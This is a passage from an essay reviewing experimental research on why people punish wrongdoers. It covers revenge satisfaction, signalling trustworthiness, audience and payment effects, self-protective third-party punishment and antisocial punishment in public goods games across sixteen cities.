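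Some people do not want to explain why they punish. In an earlier hypothetical version, participants could choose any cut and send one of several messages or none. Of those who took the whole dollar, 72% told the offender why, but 23% sent no message. One wrote that the offender "does not deserve an explanation". Readers also seem to prefer revenge that the offender understands. According to Chicago Booth's *What Revenge Seekers Are Really After*, the same researchers studied nearly 100 real revenge stories on Quora and found that the best predictor of a story's popularity was whether the offender had learned the reason for the revenge. However, popularity is only indirect evidence of what the avengers wanted.

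### Whether punishers want the offender to change

The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer has studied two explanations of why revenge satisfies victims. In the first, which he calls comparative suffering, a victim is satisfied if the offender suffers, even by accident. In the second, the offender has to understand why the victim took revenge. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, tested both by varying whether revenge or fate made an offender suffer, and whether he showed that he understood the reason. They measured how quickly victims recognised words related to aggression, rather than asking them how they felt. People tend to keep a goal in mind until they have achieved it, so a victim who still wants revenge should recognise such words more quickly. By this measure, victims came closest to fulfilling their goal when they had taken revenge and the offender understood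 why.

*What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?* (Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, 2011) had less clear results. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, students in the first study were as satisfied when the offender lost money by chance as when they took revenge themselves, which supports comparative suffering. But avengers also tended to be more satisfied if the offender sent a message suggesting that he realized he had done wrong.

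Later experiments suggest that punishment may not satisfy victims even when the offender understands why they were punished. According to *Victims want to change, not just punish, offenders* (2014), a news report on experiments by Friederike Funk, Gollwitzer and others, punishment satisfied victims only if it changed the offender's attitude.

People who punish may be pleased by a result they weren't aiming for. A victim might want the offender to suffer and then be pleasantly surprised by his apology. She might also be just as pleased by an apology from an unpunished offender. Hechler, Funk and Kessler (2023), in *Not revenge, but change is sweet*, argue that an offender's change and his punishment contribute independently to a victim's sense of justice. If so, experiments in which punishment and change always occur together can make it seem that victims punish to change people.

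*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* studied decisions to punish rather than satisfaction afterwards. In a public goods game with real money, some players knew they would later learn whether the others regretted their contributions and how much they would contribute next time, while the rest knew they would not. Among the 203 people in the main analysis, those who expected to learn this punished no more than those who did not. About 70% of the players punished nobody, which made any effect hard to detect.

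A larger problem is that the researchers varied only whether the punisher would hear about any change in the free-rider's behavior. Someone who wants a free-rider to reform has the same reason to punish him either way. The result therefore suggests that players were not punishing for the satisfaction of hearing that a free-rider had reformed, but it is weak evidence about whether they wanted free-riders to reform.

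In *Third-Party Punishment*, Tan and Xiao (2018) instead varied whether a fine could affect behaviour in the game. Two players chose whether to cooperate, and each could then propose to fine the other. A third party, who paid nothing, decided which fines to approve. In one version, the players saw these decisions before choosing whether to cooperate, so the threat of a fine could deter them. In the other, they saw the decisions only afterwards. The table shows how often third parties approved fines proposed against uncooperative players.

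| Third party | Players see the decisions beforehand | Players see them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 59% | 57% |
| Group of three | 43% | 24% |

The individuals approved about as many fines when the fines came too late to affect the game. They may still have wanted to teach the players a lesson for later, since the players learned of the fines in both versions. The groups discussed each decision by text, so someone may have pointed out that a late fine would achieve nothing, which would have given the other members something like the correction test. If so, some individuals were probably following a rule that they would have dropped after a short conversation.

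This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because each version had only about 30 groups and the difference between versions was borderline significant (p = 0.06). The difference was clearer when the player proposing the fine had cooperated. In those cases, groups approved 57% of fines beforehand and 34% afterwards. Groups also had to agree unanimously, which probably made them more lenient in both versions but would not by itself explain why they approved fewer late fines.

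Outside the laboratory, people often do not tell the offender anything. Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022), in *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, asked 308 British adults to imagine an offence at a party. Participants thought the offender deserved more punishment when the damage was severe (an average rating of 5.3 out of 7) than when it was slight (4.4). The researchers also tried to vary how many guests would see the punishment. This made no difference, but participants hadn't noticed the variation, so the result is weak evidence on whether they wanted to deter other guests.

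Participants were much more willing to gossip about the offender or exclude him than to confront him, with average ratings of 3.7 and 2.3. Gossip may harm him without his learning who did it or why. Because confronting him is risky, this preference suggests that many people will give up the chance to explain if explaining could get them hurt, not that they don't care whether he understands.

### What punishers feel

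In 2004 Dominique de Quervain, Ernst Fehr and colleagues scanned the brains of men as they decided whether to punish someone for betraying their trust. The dorsal striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, was more active when the punishment took real money than when it was only symbolic. Men with more activity there were willing to pay more to punish. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* cites this as evidence that people expect to find revenge satisfying.

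Crockett and colleagues warn against reading too much into such scans. The striatum also responds when people expect a distant reward, so its activity could reflect the expected benefits of deterrence. The striatum is sometimes active during unpleasant experiences too.

Even clear proof that punishment pleases people would not show that they want it for its own sake, because pleasure is evidence that a person got something she wanted, but not of why she wanted it. A traveller is pleased to find her lost train ticket, although she wants it only to travel. Similarly, someone who punishes to prevent crime may be pleased to see a thief convicted.

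Punishing often feels worse than people expect. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The paradoxical consequences of revenge*, report three studies in which people expected to feel better after punishing an offender, but punishing made them feel worse. One reason was that punishers kept thinking about the offender, while people who had not punished moved on. People also did not foresee that carrying out a punishment feels different from watching one.

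Other experiments have found that people take some pleasure in revenge. Andreas Eder and Vanessa Mitschke had participants play against two supposed opponents, one of whom repeatedly blasted them with noise. Participants pressed a key to choose whom to punish, but on some trials a computer secretly made the choice, according to The Psychologist. According to idw, a German science news service, people who wanted revenge felt more positive after getting it, but even more positive when nobody was punished.

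Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge is generally unlikely to satisfy the avenger, and that he was interested in the exceptions. Some avengers may also hide their pleasure. In one study in *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?*, participants judged people who felt good about taking revenge to be less moral than those who felt bad about it.

Punishers who end up miserable may still have punished to feel better, not knowing it wouldn't work. Testing this requires changing what people expect to feel, as Gollwitzer and the psychologist Brad Bushman did. In-Mind reports that their participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood, so a better mood was not their only aim.

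People who feel miserable after punishing someone may still have wanted the punishment for its own sake. A man who testifies against his brother because he thinks justice requires it may get the verdict he wanted and feel terrible.

### Suffering, acknowledgement and changed conduct

Someone who wants to punish an offender may want the offender to suffer or lose something, to acknowledge having done wrong, or to behave better. Ordinary punishment can bring about all three. Suppose the former employer of the bookkeeper who stole $10,000 secretly arranges for her to lose her savings, and she never suspects him. She is worse off, but she has acknowledged nothing and is no more honest. If she instead admits on her deathbed that she wronged him, it is too late for her to change her conduct. If she takes a job where constant audits keep her honest, she may behave well without ever regretting the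 theft.

An employer who would be glad of the first outcome, even if nobody benefited, values her loss for its own sake. Crockett and colleagues' hidden fines are the best evidence so far that some people want to punish for this reason. An employer who wants punishment only as a way to influence her future conduct should accept the audits instead.

The employer may want her to admit her guilt because this will make her honest, or he may want it for its own sake, as avengers in fiction do when they make sure a villain knows why he is about to die. Even the second wish differs from wanting her to suffer, because an employer who wanted only a sincere admission would have no reason to punish her if she gave one before being punished.

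Researchers could therefore let punishers send the offender a message without taking anything from him. Punishers who want only to improve his behaviour should often accept this option. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that leaves him worse off. Molnar and colleagues' hypothetical version came close to offering this choice. Of the 109 participants who told the offender that he had been unfair, 106 also cut his bonus. But the messages were written to explain a cut. A participant who took nothing could only have told him that he was receiving $1 out of $1 because he had been unfair, which makes no sense.

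In a similar, earlier experiment in 2005, Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found that people punish less when they can tell the offender how they feel. So some punishers take the offender's money partly because they have no other way to tell him.

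## Reputation, signalling and self-protection as explanations

People who see someone punish an offender may trust the punisher more afterwards. A worker who rebukes a colleague for cheating customers, for example, seems unlikely to cheat them himself. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) modelled this idea mathematically in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. If they are right, people who pay to punish on a stranger's behalf may get their money back, because others become more willing to deal with them.

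### Why observers should trust a punisher

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a hidden quality because people who have the quality usually lose less by performing it. In this model the quality is trustworthiness. Trustworthy people gain most by cooperating when others trust them, while exploitative people gain most by cheating.

Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why trustworthy people should lose less by punishing. The first is that people often benefit from honesty and from punishing in the same circumstances. A shopkeeper who will need her neighbours' help for years has good reason to treat them fairly, and also to defend them, because a neighbour she defends may return the favour. Someone leaving town next week gains little from either. The second reason is that trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation and help them punish.

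Suppose a woman is choosing a business partner from 200 candidates, half of them trustworthy and half exploitative. She would gain $10 from a trustworthy partner and lose $20 to an exploitative one. If she can't tell them apart, she would lose $5 on average by picking someone, so she works alone.

Now suppose becoming her partner is worth $6 to each candidate, and each has seen a theft and could punish the thief. Punishing costs $3 for 40 of the trustworthy candidates and 10 of the exploitative ones, and $9 for everyone else. If she accepts only punishers, the 50 candidates who can punish for $3 will do so and the others won't.

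| Candidates | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Her average gain from accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | −$5 |
| Those who punish | 40 | 10 | $4 |
| Those who don't punish | 60 | 90 | −$8 |

She should therefore accept punishers and refuse everyone else. No one can do better by changing strategy alone, so this arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. In general, let *b* be the share of trustworthy candidates times the gain from accepting one, and *c* the share of exploitative candidates times the loss from accepting one. She gains on average by accepting a punisher if trustworthy candidates are more than *c*/*b* times as likely as exploitative ones to lose little by punishing. Here they are four times as likely, and *c*/*b* is 2.

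Punishment loses its value as a signal if she can also see who helps people in need. Suppose helping is cheap for 80 of the trustworthy candidates and 10 of the exploitative ones, in the same proportions whether or not punishing is cheap for them. Of the candidates who can punish cheaply but can't help cheaply, 8 are trustworthy and 9 exploitative, so accepting one would cost her almost $6 on average. Of those who can help cheaply but can't punish cheaply, 48 are trustworthy and 9 exploitative, so accepting one would earn her more than $5 on average. She should therefore choose helpers and ignore punishment, and candidates who were punishing only to impress her should stop.

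### Testing the signal

Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with 1,199 pairs of people. One member of each pair, the Signaller, first took part in a third-party punishment game with other players. Some Signallers could punish a player who refused to share money, some could share money themselves, and some could do both. The other member, the Chooser, then decided how much money to entrust to the Signaller, depending on what the Signaller had done. The experimenters tripled this sum, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

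| | Signaller could only punish | Signaller could punish and help |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra share of their money that Choosers sent to punishers | 16 points | 4 points |
| Extra share that punishers returned | 8 points | −0.3 points |

When punishing was the only available signal, punishers were more trustworthy than non-punishers, and Choosers trusted them more. When Signallers could also help, fewer of them punished, and those who did were no more trustworthy than the rest. About 81% of Signallers helped whether or not they could also punish.

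Signallers in this game had no way to retaliate, so fear of punishers is an unlikely reason for Choosers to have sent them more money. In a further experiment, the second stage was an ultimatum game, in which Choosers could gain by making better offers to people who retaliate. In that game, Choosers offered punishers only 3 points more than non-punishers.

These results are good evidence that some people punish to look trustworthy. But they leave much of the punishment unexplained, because 30% of Signallers still punished when it gained them little extra trust.

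### Audiences

A more direct test is to vary who will know about the punishment. In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) induced some participants to wrong others, then let third parties pay to punish the wrongdoers. The first experiment used a trust game. The second used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Third parties punished more when they had an audience, even if it was only the experimenter.

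That last result complicates the evidence from anonymous games. Crockett and colleagues hid fines from the trustees who paid them, but the researchers still needed to see the fines to calculate everyone's pay. A punisher who wanted to seem fair to the researchers therefore had a reason to impose even a hidden fine.

### Reputation when nobody is watching

In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) argue that concern for reputation can affect people even when they have no audience. Other people can usually see what we do, and checking each time whether someone is watching takes effort and may make us look calculating. Many people may therefore behave by default as if others will find out.

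Jordan and Rand give the example of a woman who misses an office collection for the homeless because of a meeting, then sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. None of her colleagues is there. If they were, they would learn more about her from seeing her rebuke the stranger than if she had already shown she cared about homeless people by donating. If she behaves by default as though they were watching, she may be angrier at the stranger, and more likely to rebuke him, than if she had donated.

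To test this, Jordan and Rand ran anonymous online games in which one player had 30 cents and could give half to another. Participants learned or imagined that this player had refused to share. Some participants had already had a chance to share their own money with someone else, or knew they would get one. In one set of experiments participants rated their outrage, and in another they could pay 5 cents to take 15 from the selfish player. For comparison, the last row shows games in which a later partner would learn what the participant had done.

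| Response to a player who refused to share | Participant had no chance to share | Participant had a chance to share |
|---|---|---|
| Average outrage, from 0 to 100 (8,440 people) | 35.2 | 30.2 |
| Paid to punish anonymously (6,076 people) | 32% | 27% |
| Paid to punish when a later partner would know (3,422 people) | 39% | 30% |

The selfish player had done the same thing in both columns, so what he deserved can't explain the difference. Participants who had no chance to share also thought punishing him would do more for a person's reputation. This belief statistically accounted for 61% of the difference in outrage in the experiments that measured it. But the researchers asked about it only after participants had rated their outrage, so the outrage may have influenced the belief.

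Another possible explanation is that people who had just kept their own money felt they had no right to condemn someone else for doing so. About two weeks after one experiment, Jordan and Rand gave 2,056 of its participants a chance to share, to find out who was generous. In the original experiment, having a chance to share had reduced anger even among the generous participants, who had no reason to feel hypocritical. The effect was larger among the others, so some of them probably did feel hypocritical. The results for punishment were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

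If people punish out of habit, those who think carefully should be more likely to notice that the habit doesn't apply in an anonymous game. Jordan and Rand measured careful thinking by how well participants understood the game and by their score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and participants have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (5 minutes, not 100). In the anonymous games, the chance to share clearly reduced punishment among people who did worse on these measures, but had no clear effect among those who did better. When a later partner would know how participants had acted, the chance to share reduced punishment among careful thinkers too.

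This pattern fits the theory, but a direct statistical comparison of the anonymous and public games gave only weak support for it. People who misunderstood the game may also have missed that it was anonymous. In one experiment, only 58% of participants correctly said that no other player could affect their pay, although the wording of the question may have misled some of them. In another experiment with better wording, 83% answered correctly. The chance to share still reduced outrage among those who answered correctly, and it also reduced their punishment in the one experiment that tested this.

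Giving people a chance to share reduced anonymous punishment by only about a sixth. Concern for reputation could still explain some of the rest, because punishment still has some value as a signal when people can also share. Participants in one experiment also said they had cared somewhat more about seeming good to themselves than to other people or the researchers. Anonymity doesn't remove that motive, because people know what they did even when no one else does.

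### What observers admire in a punisher

Punishing does not always improve a person's reputation. *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity* (Seubert and Böckler, 2025) reports two experiments, with 48 and 50 participants, in which people read about everyday incidents. In one incident, a handball player took a teammate's headphones, pushed him or mocked his cheap clothes, and a third player responded by tearing off the offender's keychain, seizing his arm or giving him the cold shoulder. Participants rated the punisher's warmth and competence, and how much they would like him as a friend or team leader. They rated punishers more favourably when the punishment was psychological, such as the cold shoulder, when it was of the same type as the offence, and when it was milder.

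Someone who wanted to impress these observers would therefore match the punishment to the offence, much as a retributivist would. *Punitive but Discerning* (eight studies, 15,472 Americans) similarly found that concern for reputation can lead people to punish when it is unclear whether the target deserves it, but does not make them less sensitive to moral nuance. So close attention to desert does not prove that a person cares about desert for its own sake, since she may care about the opinion of people who do.

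Critics of online outrage sometimes suspect that people win admiration by condemning others without hearing the other side. Jordan and Kteily (2023) tested this with 10,343 Americans across four studies in *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*. Participants could read articles opposing a punitive political petition before deciding whether to sign it. An evaluator from their own party saw nothing, only whether they signed, or both whether they signed and whether they chose to read the articles.

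Evaluators thought better of people who signed and gave them more money. When evaluators could see who signed, more people signed, including more who had not read the articles giving the other side. But evaluators preferred signers who had read them. When evaluators could also see who had read the articles, more people read them, and signing without reading became no more common. People therefore signed for approval, some without bothering to read first, but they did not avoid reading in order to look virtuous.

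Observers may still value a punisher who doesn't first consider what she will gain by punishing. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, found that people who cooperate without calculating first are trusted more than those who calculate, and are in fact more trustworthy. If the same is true of punishment, a sincere desire to see offenders punished could be better for a person's reputation than a calculated pretence.

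### Paying people to punish

Rai (2022), in *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment*, found that observers care why someone punishes. In four online experiments with 1,495 American adults, participants thought punishers who accepted payment had worse character and that their punishments were less morally acceptable. In an economic game with real money, offering third parties a bonus for punishing unfair offers cut their willingness to punish nearly in half.

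Rai found that small payments made people less willing to punish. This is surprising if people simply want offenders to suffer, because the offender's loss is just as deserved when the punisher earns something by it, so a bonus should make punishing more attractive. The result makes more sense if people punish partly to show good character, because observers can't tell whether a paid punisher cares about fairness or is just greedy. Willingness recovered when Rai offered large enough payments or told participants that punishing for pay still shows good character.

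A retributivist could try to explain the drop differently. She might object that taking money turns a deserved punishment into a business transaction. Hearing that paid punishment still signals virtue might then reassure her that it is acceptable, not only that others will admire it. But someone with a firm principle against punishing for profit should not abandon it because the profit gets larger.

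### Punishing to protect oneself

In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016) propose that bystanders punish to protect themselves. In the small groups in which humans evolved, someone who mistreated one person might well mistreat a witness next. Punishing the offender could teach him to treat the witness better, a form of special deterrence in which the punisher is the potential victim.

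In their first study, 119 people, mostly students, played a third-party punishment game in which a dictator divided $10 with a recipient. The punisher had $5, and each dollar she spent removed a fifth of what the dictator kept. The study added a measure of how much dictators valued the other players. Each dictator made one series of choices between money for himself and money for the recipient, and another between money for himself and money for the punisher. A dictator who would give up at most $5 for another player to get $20 valued that player's money at a quarter of his own. Punishers earned money for guessing these choices correctly.

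Dictators who gave the recipient less also valued the punisher less, with a correlation of 0.43, so their stinginess was evidence of how they might treat others. Punishers seemed to understand this, since they expected a stingy dictator to value them as little as he valued the recipient. They also punished more when they thought he valued them less. However, their guesses about how much he valued the recipient predicted punishment just as well, so this study couldn't show whether they cared about his treatment of the recipient or of themselves.

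Krasnow and colleagues therefore ran a second study online with 395 people. Dictators gave each of three other players either 10 or 50 cents out of a dollar. Punishers who knew only how the dictator had treated one other person spent about 5 cents more on punishing him if he had been stingy. When punishers knew how he had treated both them and another person, their own treatment explained 19% of the variation in punishment, while the other person's explained less than 3%, which could easily be chance. When punishers learned how he had treated two strangers, they gave neither one's treatment priority.

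Someone who wants stingy people to get what they deserve should punish a dictator who gave her 50 cents but gave a stranger 10 cents. These punishers hardly did so. Krasnow and colleagues point out that this also counts against the signalling explanation, because punishing someone who has treated you well is an excellent way to show a disinterested commitment to fairness.

But other motives could also explain these results. A punisher who got 50 cents may have felt grateful to the dictator, and one who got 10 may have wanted revenge without thinking about how he would treat her later. The researchers also asked participants, while they were deciding on punishment, to guess how much the dictator valued them, which may have made them think about their own interests. And the theory doesn't easily explain why so few of Pedersen and colleagues' witnesses punished the dictator, since they were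 paired with him after seeing him take money from somebody else.

### Whether the desire could still be for its own sake

These theories can explain why people want to punish without showing that they want it as a means to something else. Jordan and colleagues accept that punishers may simply feel moral outrage and never think about their reputations. Krasnow and colleagues compare punishment with men's attraction to women, which persists even when the men know the women are using contraception and so can't conceive.

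This distinction between function and motive can explain even some desires that vary with reputation. People get hungrier when they smell fresh bread, but they still want to eat. Similarly, people who have had no chance to show their generosity may be angrier at a selfish stranger, but they may still want him to suffer. Jordan and Rand's findings on outrage fit this explanation well, because the chance to share also affected the outrage of careful thinkers, who had nothing to gain by reporting it.

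The distinction is less helpful when people change their behaviour because of what they expect others to think. To include this in the earlier formula, let *r* be the value a person places on what punishing does for her reputation. She will punish if

*d* + *nv* + *r* > *k*.

In the experiment with Signallers and Choosers, agreeing to punish cost at most 5 cents, according to the stakes Jordan and Rand report. Signallers who agreed got about 14 cents more from the Chooser when they could punish but not help, and less than 4 cents more when they could do both. At least 11% of Signallers would apparently have punished in the first case but not in the second. These Signallers may have valued punishing selfish players for its own sake, but not enough to pay for it without the larger reward.

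Rai's bonus should have added to the left side of the formula, but it made people less willing to punish, so some of them must have expected to lose more in reputation or self-respect than they would earn. This does not show that *d* was zero, because someone may want an offender to suffer and still refuse to punish him if taking the money would look greedy. The audience experiments have the same limit. They show that people punish more when *r* is higher, but not what people would want if *r* were zero.

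The 27% of people in Jordan and Rand's anonymous games who paid to punish after having a chance to share are harder to explain by reputation. Some may have acted out of habit, without considering that nobody would know. Habit is a less convincing explanation for the careful thinkers, some of whom still punished, though less often than other people. Some of these punishers may have wanted to reduce inequality or to think well of themselves, but they are more likely than most to have wanted punishment for its own sake.

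## Punishment of people who cooperate

Some players pay to punish people who have been generous. Paying to punish a selfish player, as people did in most of the games so far, is therefore weaker evidence of a wish for justice than it first appears. Most of the evidence on punishing generous players comes from the public goods game.

### A round of the game

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used the four-player version described earlier. Everyone starts with 20 tokens, and each token put into the common project pays every player 0.4 tokens, so each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything and keeps 20 if nobody contributes. Players choose their contributions at the same time, and can then spend up to 10 tokens on punishing each of the others. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

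Suppose Ann and Ben contribute 20 tokens each, Cara contributes 10 and Dan contributes nothing. The project holds 50 tokens, so it pays each player 20. Ann then spends 4 tokens to punish Dan, and Dan spends 3 to punish Ann.

| Player | Contributes | Earnings before punishment | Spends on punishing | Loses to punishment | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
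| Cara | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Dan | 0 | 40 | 3 | 12 | 25 |

The two punishments destroy 28 of the group's 110 tokens. Ann's fine gives Dan a reason to contribute more next time, but Dan's fine gives Ann a reason to contribute less. Dan already had twice as much as Ann, so he was not reducing inequality. They decided at the same moment, so he was not responding to her fine, though he may have expected it.

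Herrmann and colleagues call Dan's choice antisocial punishment, which they define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. The definition also covers less perverse choices. For example, a player who contributes 2 tokens and fines another who contributes 2 may think both should contribute more. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) note in *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of research on antisocial punishment, that in 12 of the 16 places Herrmann and colleagues studied, people who received such punishment did not tend to contribute less afterwards. Some antisocial punishment may therefore have been an attempt to raise contributions.

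### Sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Groups stayed together, but nobody learned who had punished whom. Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did, by broadly similar amounts. Antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had matched or exceeded the punisher's contribution, varied far more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities it was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. The table lists seven of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

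| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Antisocial punishment cannot fully explain the lower contributions, because students in those cities already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been punished. They may have expected antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Swiss and Russian participants accurately predicted how much antisocial punishment there would be in their own country.

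Herrmann and colleagues also compared the students' behaviour with two national measures. The first, from the World Values Survey, measures how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. The second is an index of the rule of law, including the quality of the police and courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries that scored low on either measure. Students also punished free-riders more in countries where people condemned cheating more strongly.

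With only 16 countries, it is hard to know which national differences matter. Sylwester and colleagues point out that antisocial punishment was also more common in poorer, less democratic and more hierarchical countries. Results also depend on the rules of the game. Students in Chengdu punished much as students in Boston did, but in a different, two-player game, students in Beijing punished far more indiscriminately than Americans did. The general finding is better established than any ranking of countries. In a 2012 study, American and Romanian students cooperated about equally without punishment, but the Romanians often punished cooperators when they could.

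### Revenge and anger

People who contributed a lot are the most likely to fine a free-rider. A free-rider who wants revenge but doesn't know who fined him can therefore make a good guess that it was one of them. Herrmann and colleagues found that students spent more on antisocial punishment if others had punished them in the previous round. The effect was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven.

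In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) repeated the experiment online with 320 people from 41 countries, but reshuffled the groups every round so that players had little chance of getting back at whoever had fined them. Antisocial punishment still accounted for about a fifth of all spending on punishment. Players still punished more after others had fined them, and their punishment of free-riders rose about as much as their punishment of cooperators. This looks more like venting anger on whoever is available than taking revenge on cooperators.

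In other groups, Salahshour and colleagues made fines unpredictable, so that each unit spent on punishment removed a random amount between 0 and 6 units, still averaging 3. Spending on antisocial punishment roughly doubled. The researchers suggest that people get angry about fines that seem unfair, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

To exclude revenge entirely, researchers have to prevent anyone from fining the participants. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) did this in the second of two prisoner's dilemma experiments in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*. Participants played 25 games that counted, each against a new partner whose moves were chosen by a computer program. If a participant defected while the partner cooperated, the participant gained 20 points and the partner lost 10. The participant could then pay up to 3 points to take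 ten times as much from the partner. In the first experiment, with 544 people, partners who cooperated fined the participant for every defection. In the second, with 495 people, partners could not fine anyone.

Some people punish at random or out of general frustration, so Philippsen and colleagues used the punishment that followed mutual cooperation as a baseline. Even in the second experiment, some defectors punished cooperative partners above this baseline. These defectors were already 30 points better off than their partner from that game, and they had no fines to avenge or fear. Revenge therefore can't explain their choices, though it may explain much of the antisocial punishment in repeated games.

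### Standing, embarrassment and other norms

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishers are competing for status. Dan spent 3 tokens to remove 9 of Ann's, which increased his lead over her by 6. If he wanted only to increase his lead, he should stop punishing when each token he spends removes just one of hers.

The evidence on this prediction is mixed. In a 2005 experiment with Swiss participants, antisocial punishment disappeared when it cost the punisher as much as the target. In a 2008 experiment with Dutch speakers, it fell only from 28% to about 20% of all punishments. Even when punishing cost the punisher three times what the target lost, 13% of punishments were antisocial, although each one reduced the punisher's lead over the target.

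A 2003 experiment better supports the competitive explanation. When players could send only a reprimand that cost nobody any money, they still reprimanded free-riders but not cooperators. This suggests that antisocial punishers want cooperators to have less money, rather than to tell them that they behaved badly. People who want revenge would have this aim, as would people who want status.

Competition might even explain some punishment that looks like justice. In a 2010 experiment, people could pay a flat $1 to take as much as they liked from someone who had divided money between the two of them. In two-thirds of punishments, they took more than they needed to make the amounts equal. This is strong evidence that they wanted more than equality, but people seeking retribution might also take more than equality required.

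Generous people can also make others look mean. Sylwester and colleagues report that Americans in one experiment voted to expel group members who contributed a lot and took little, as well as the most selfish members. Philippsen and colleagues tested whether people punish whatever is unusual by telling some participants that most partners would cooperate and others that most would defect. The partners were programs that cooperated in 60% of games for the first group and 40% for the second. If people punish unusual behavior, defectors should have punished cooperators more when cooperation was rare, but in both experiments they did so more when it was common.

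Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defectors are more embarrassed when most people cooperate, and punish their partners because of it. That is plausible, but they did not measure embarrassment, and the effect was small. In both experiments, participants were much more likely to punish a partner who had exploited their cooperation than one who had cooperated while they defected.

Antisocial punishers might also be enforcing a norm that the experimenters do not share. In some societies where gifts create obligations, a few people reject offers of more than half the money, possibly because they do not want to owe the giver. A student in Athens might think that a stranger who contributes everything is showing off and deserves to lose money for it. Punishing the stranger would then be retributive, even though it discourages cooperation.

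People do enforce norms that don't benefit their group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), players could contribute to a project that brought the group no net gain. They contributed 5.6 units per round when they could punish each other and 1.6 when they couldn't, and players who contributed more than average did most of the punishing. But these players were enforcing contribution rather than stinginess. If the students in the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied had thought generosity was wrong, they should have punished the most generous people most, but in most cities, people who contributed more received less antisocial punishment.

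Individuals differed in ways that average does not show. Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, reanalysed the same data using a statistical model that groups people by how they punish. About 35% of students punished both free-riders and cooperators, and tended to punish cooperators more the more those cooperators had outcontributed them. The rest punished only free-riders, if they punished at all. The version published under the same title (Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni, 2020) set aside the 17.7% who never punished anyone. Dislike of being outdone, competition or a norm against generosity could each explain why a minority punished the most generous people most.

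Bruhin and colleagues' analysis also helps test whether antisocial punishment is just a mistake. They classified each student twice, once by the first five rounds and once by the last five. Of the 314 students who punished both kinds of people in the early rounds, 49% also did so in the later rounds, compared with 13% of the others. Random mistakes would not persist in the same people, although a lasting misunderstanding of the game could. Bruhin and colleagues found no evidence of learning, but the group shrank from 314 to 258, so a few members may have realised they were making a mistake.

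### When punishment helps the group

Even punishment aimed mainly at free-riders can leave a group poorer, because it destroys money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured how much this depends on the rules. They had 7,100 people play 360 versions of a public goods game. The versions came in pairs that were identical except that players could punish in only one of them. The pairs differed from each other in 13 other respects, including group size, the number of rounds, whether players could chat and how much a fine removed.

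In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In a second set of games, with 8 to 12 trials of each version, average earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68. Depending on the rules, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 at worst and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 at best.

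These extremes probably exaggerate the differences, since only about a third of the variation between versions reflected more than chance. Even so, a statistical model based on the first set of games predicted about half the variation in earnings in the second. Whether players could chat mattered most, while the cost and size of fines hardly mattered. More rounds made punishment more beneficial only if players could chat, perhaps because they could then agree on what to contribute and whom to punish.

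A group's losses don't show that its members weren't trying to help it. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 other people to predict how groups would do with punishment. None of the 553 did better than the statistical model, and their average predictions were hardly better than giving the same answer for every version of the game. If experts can't foresee when punishment will help, a player who punishes free-riders may wrongly expect it to make everyone richer. For the same reason, a rise in contributions doesn't show that the punishers intended it.

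### Spite and desert

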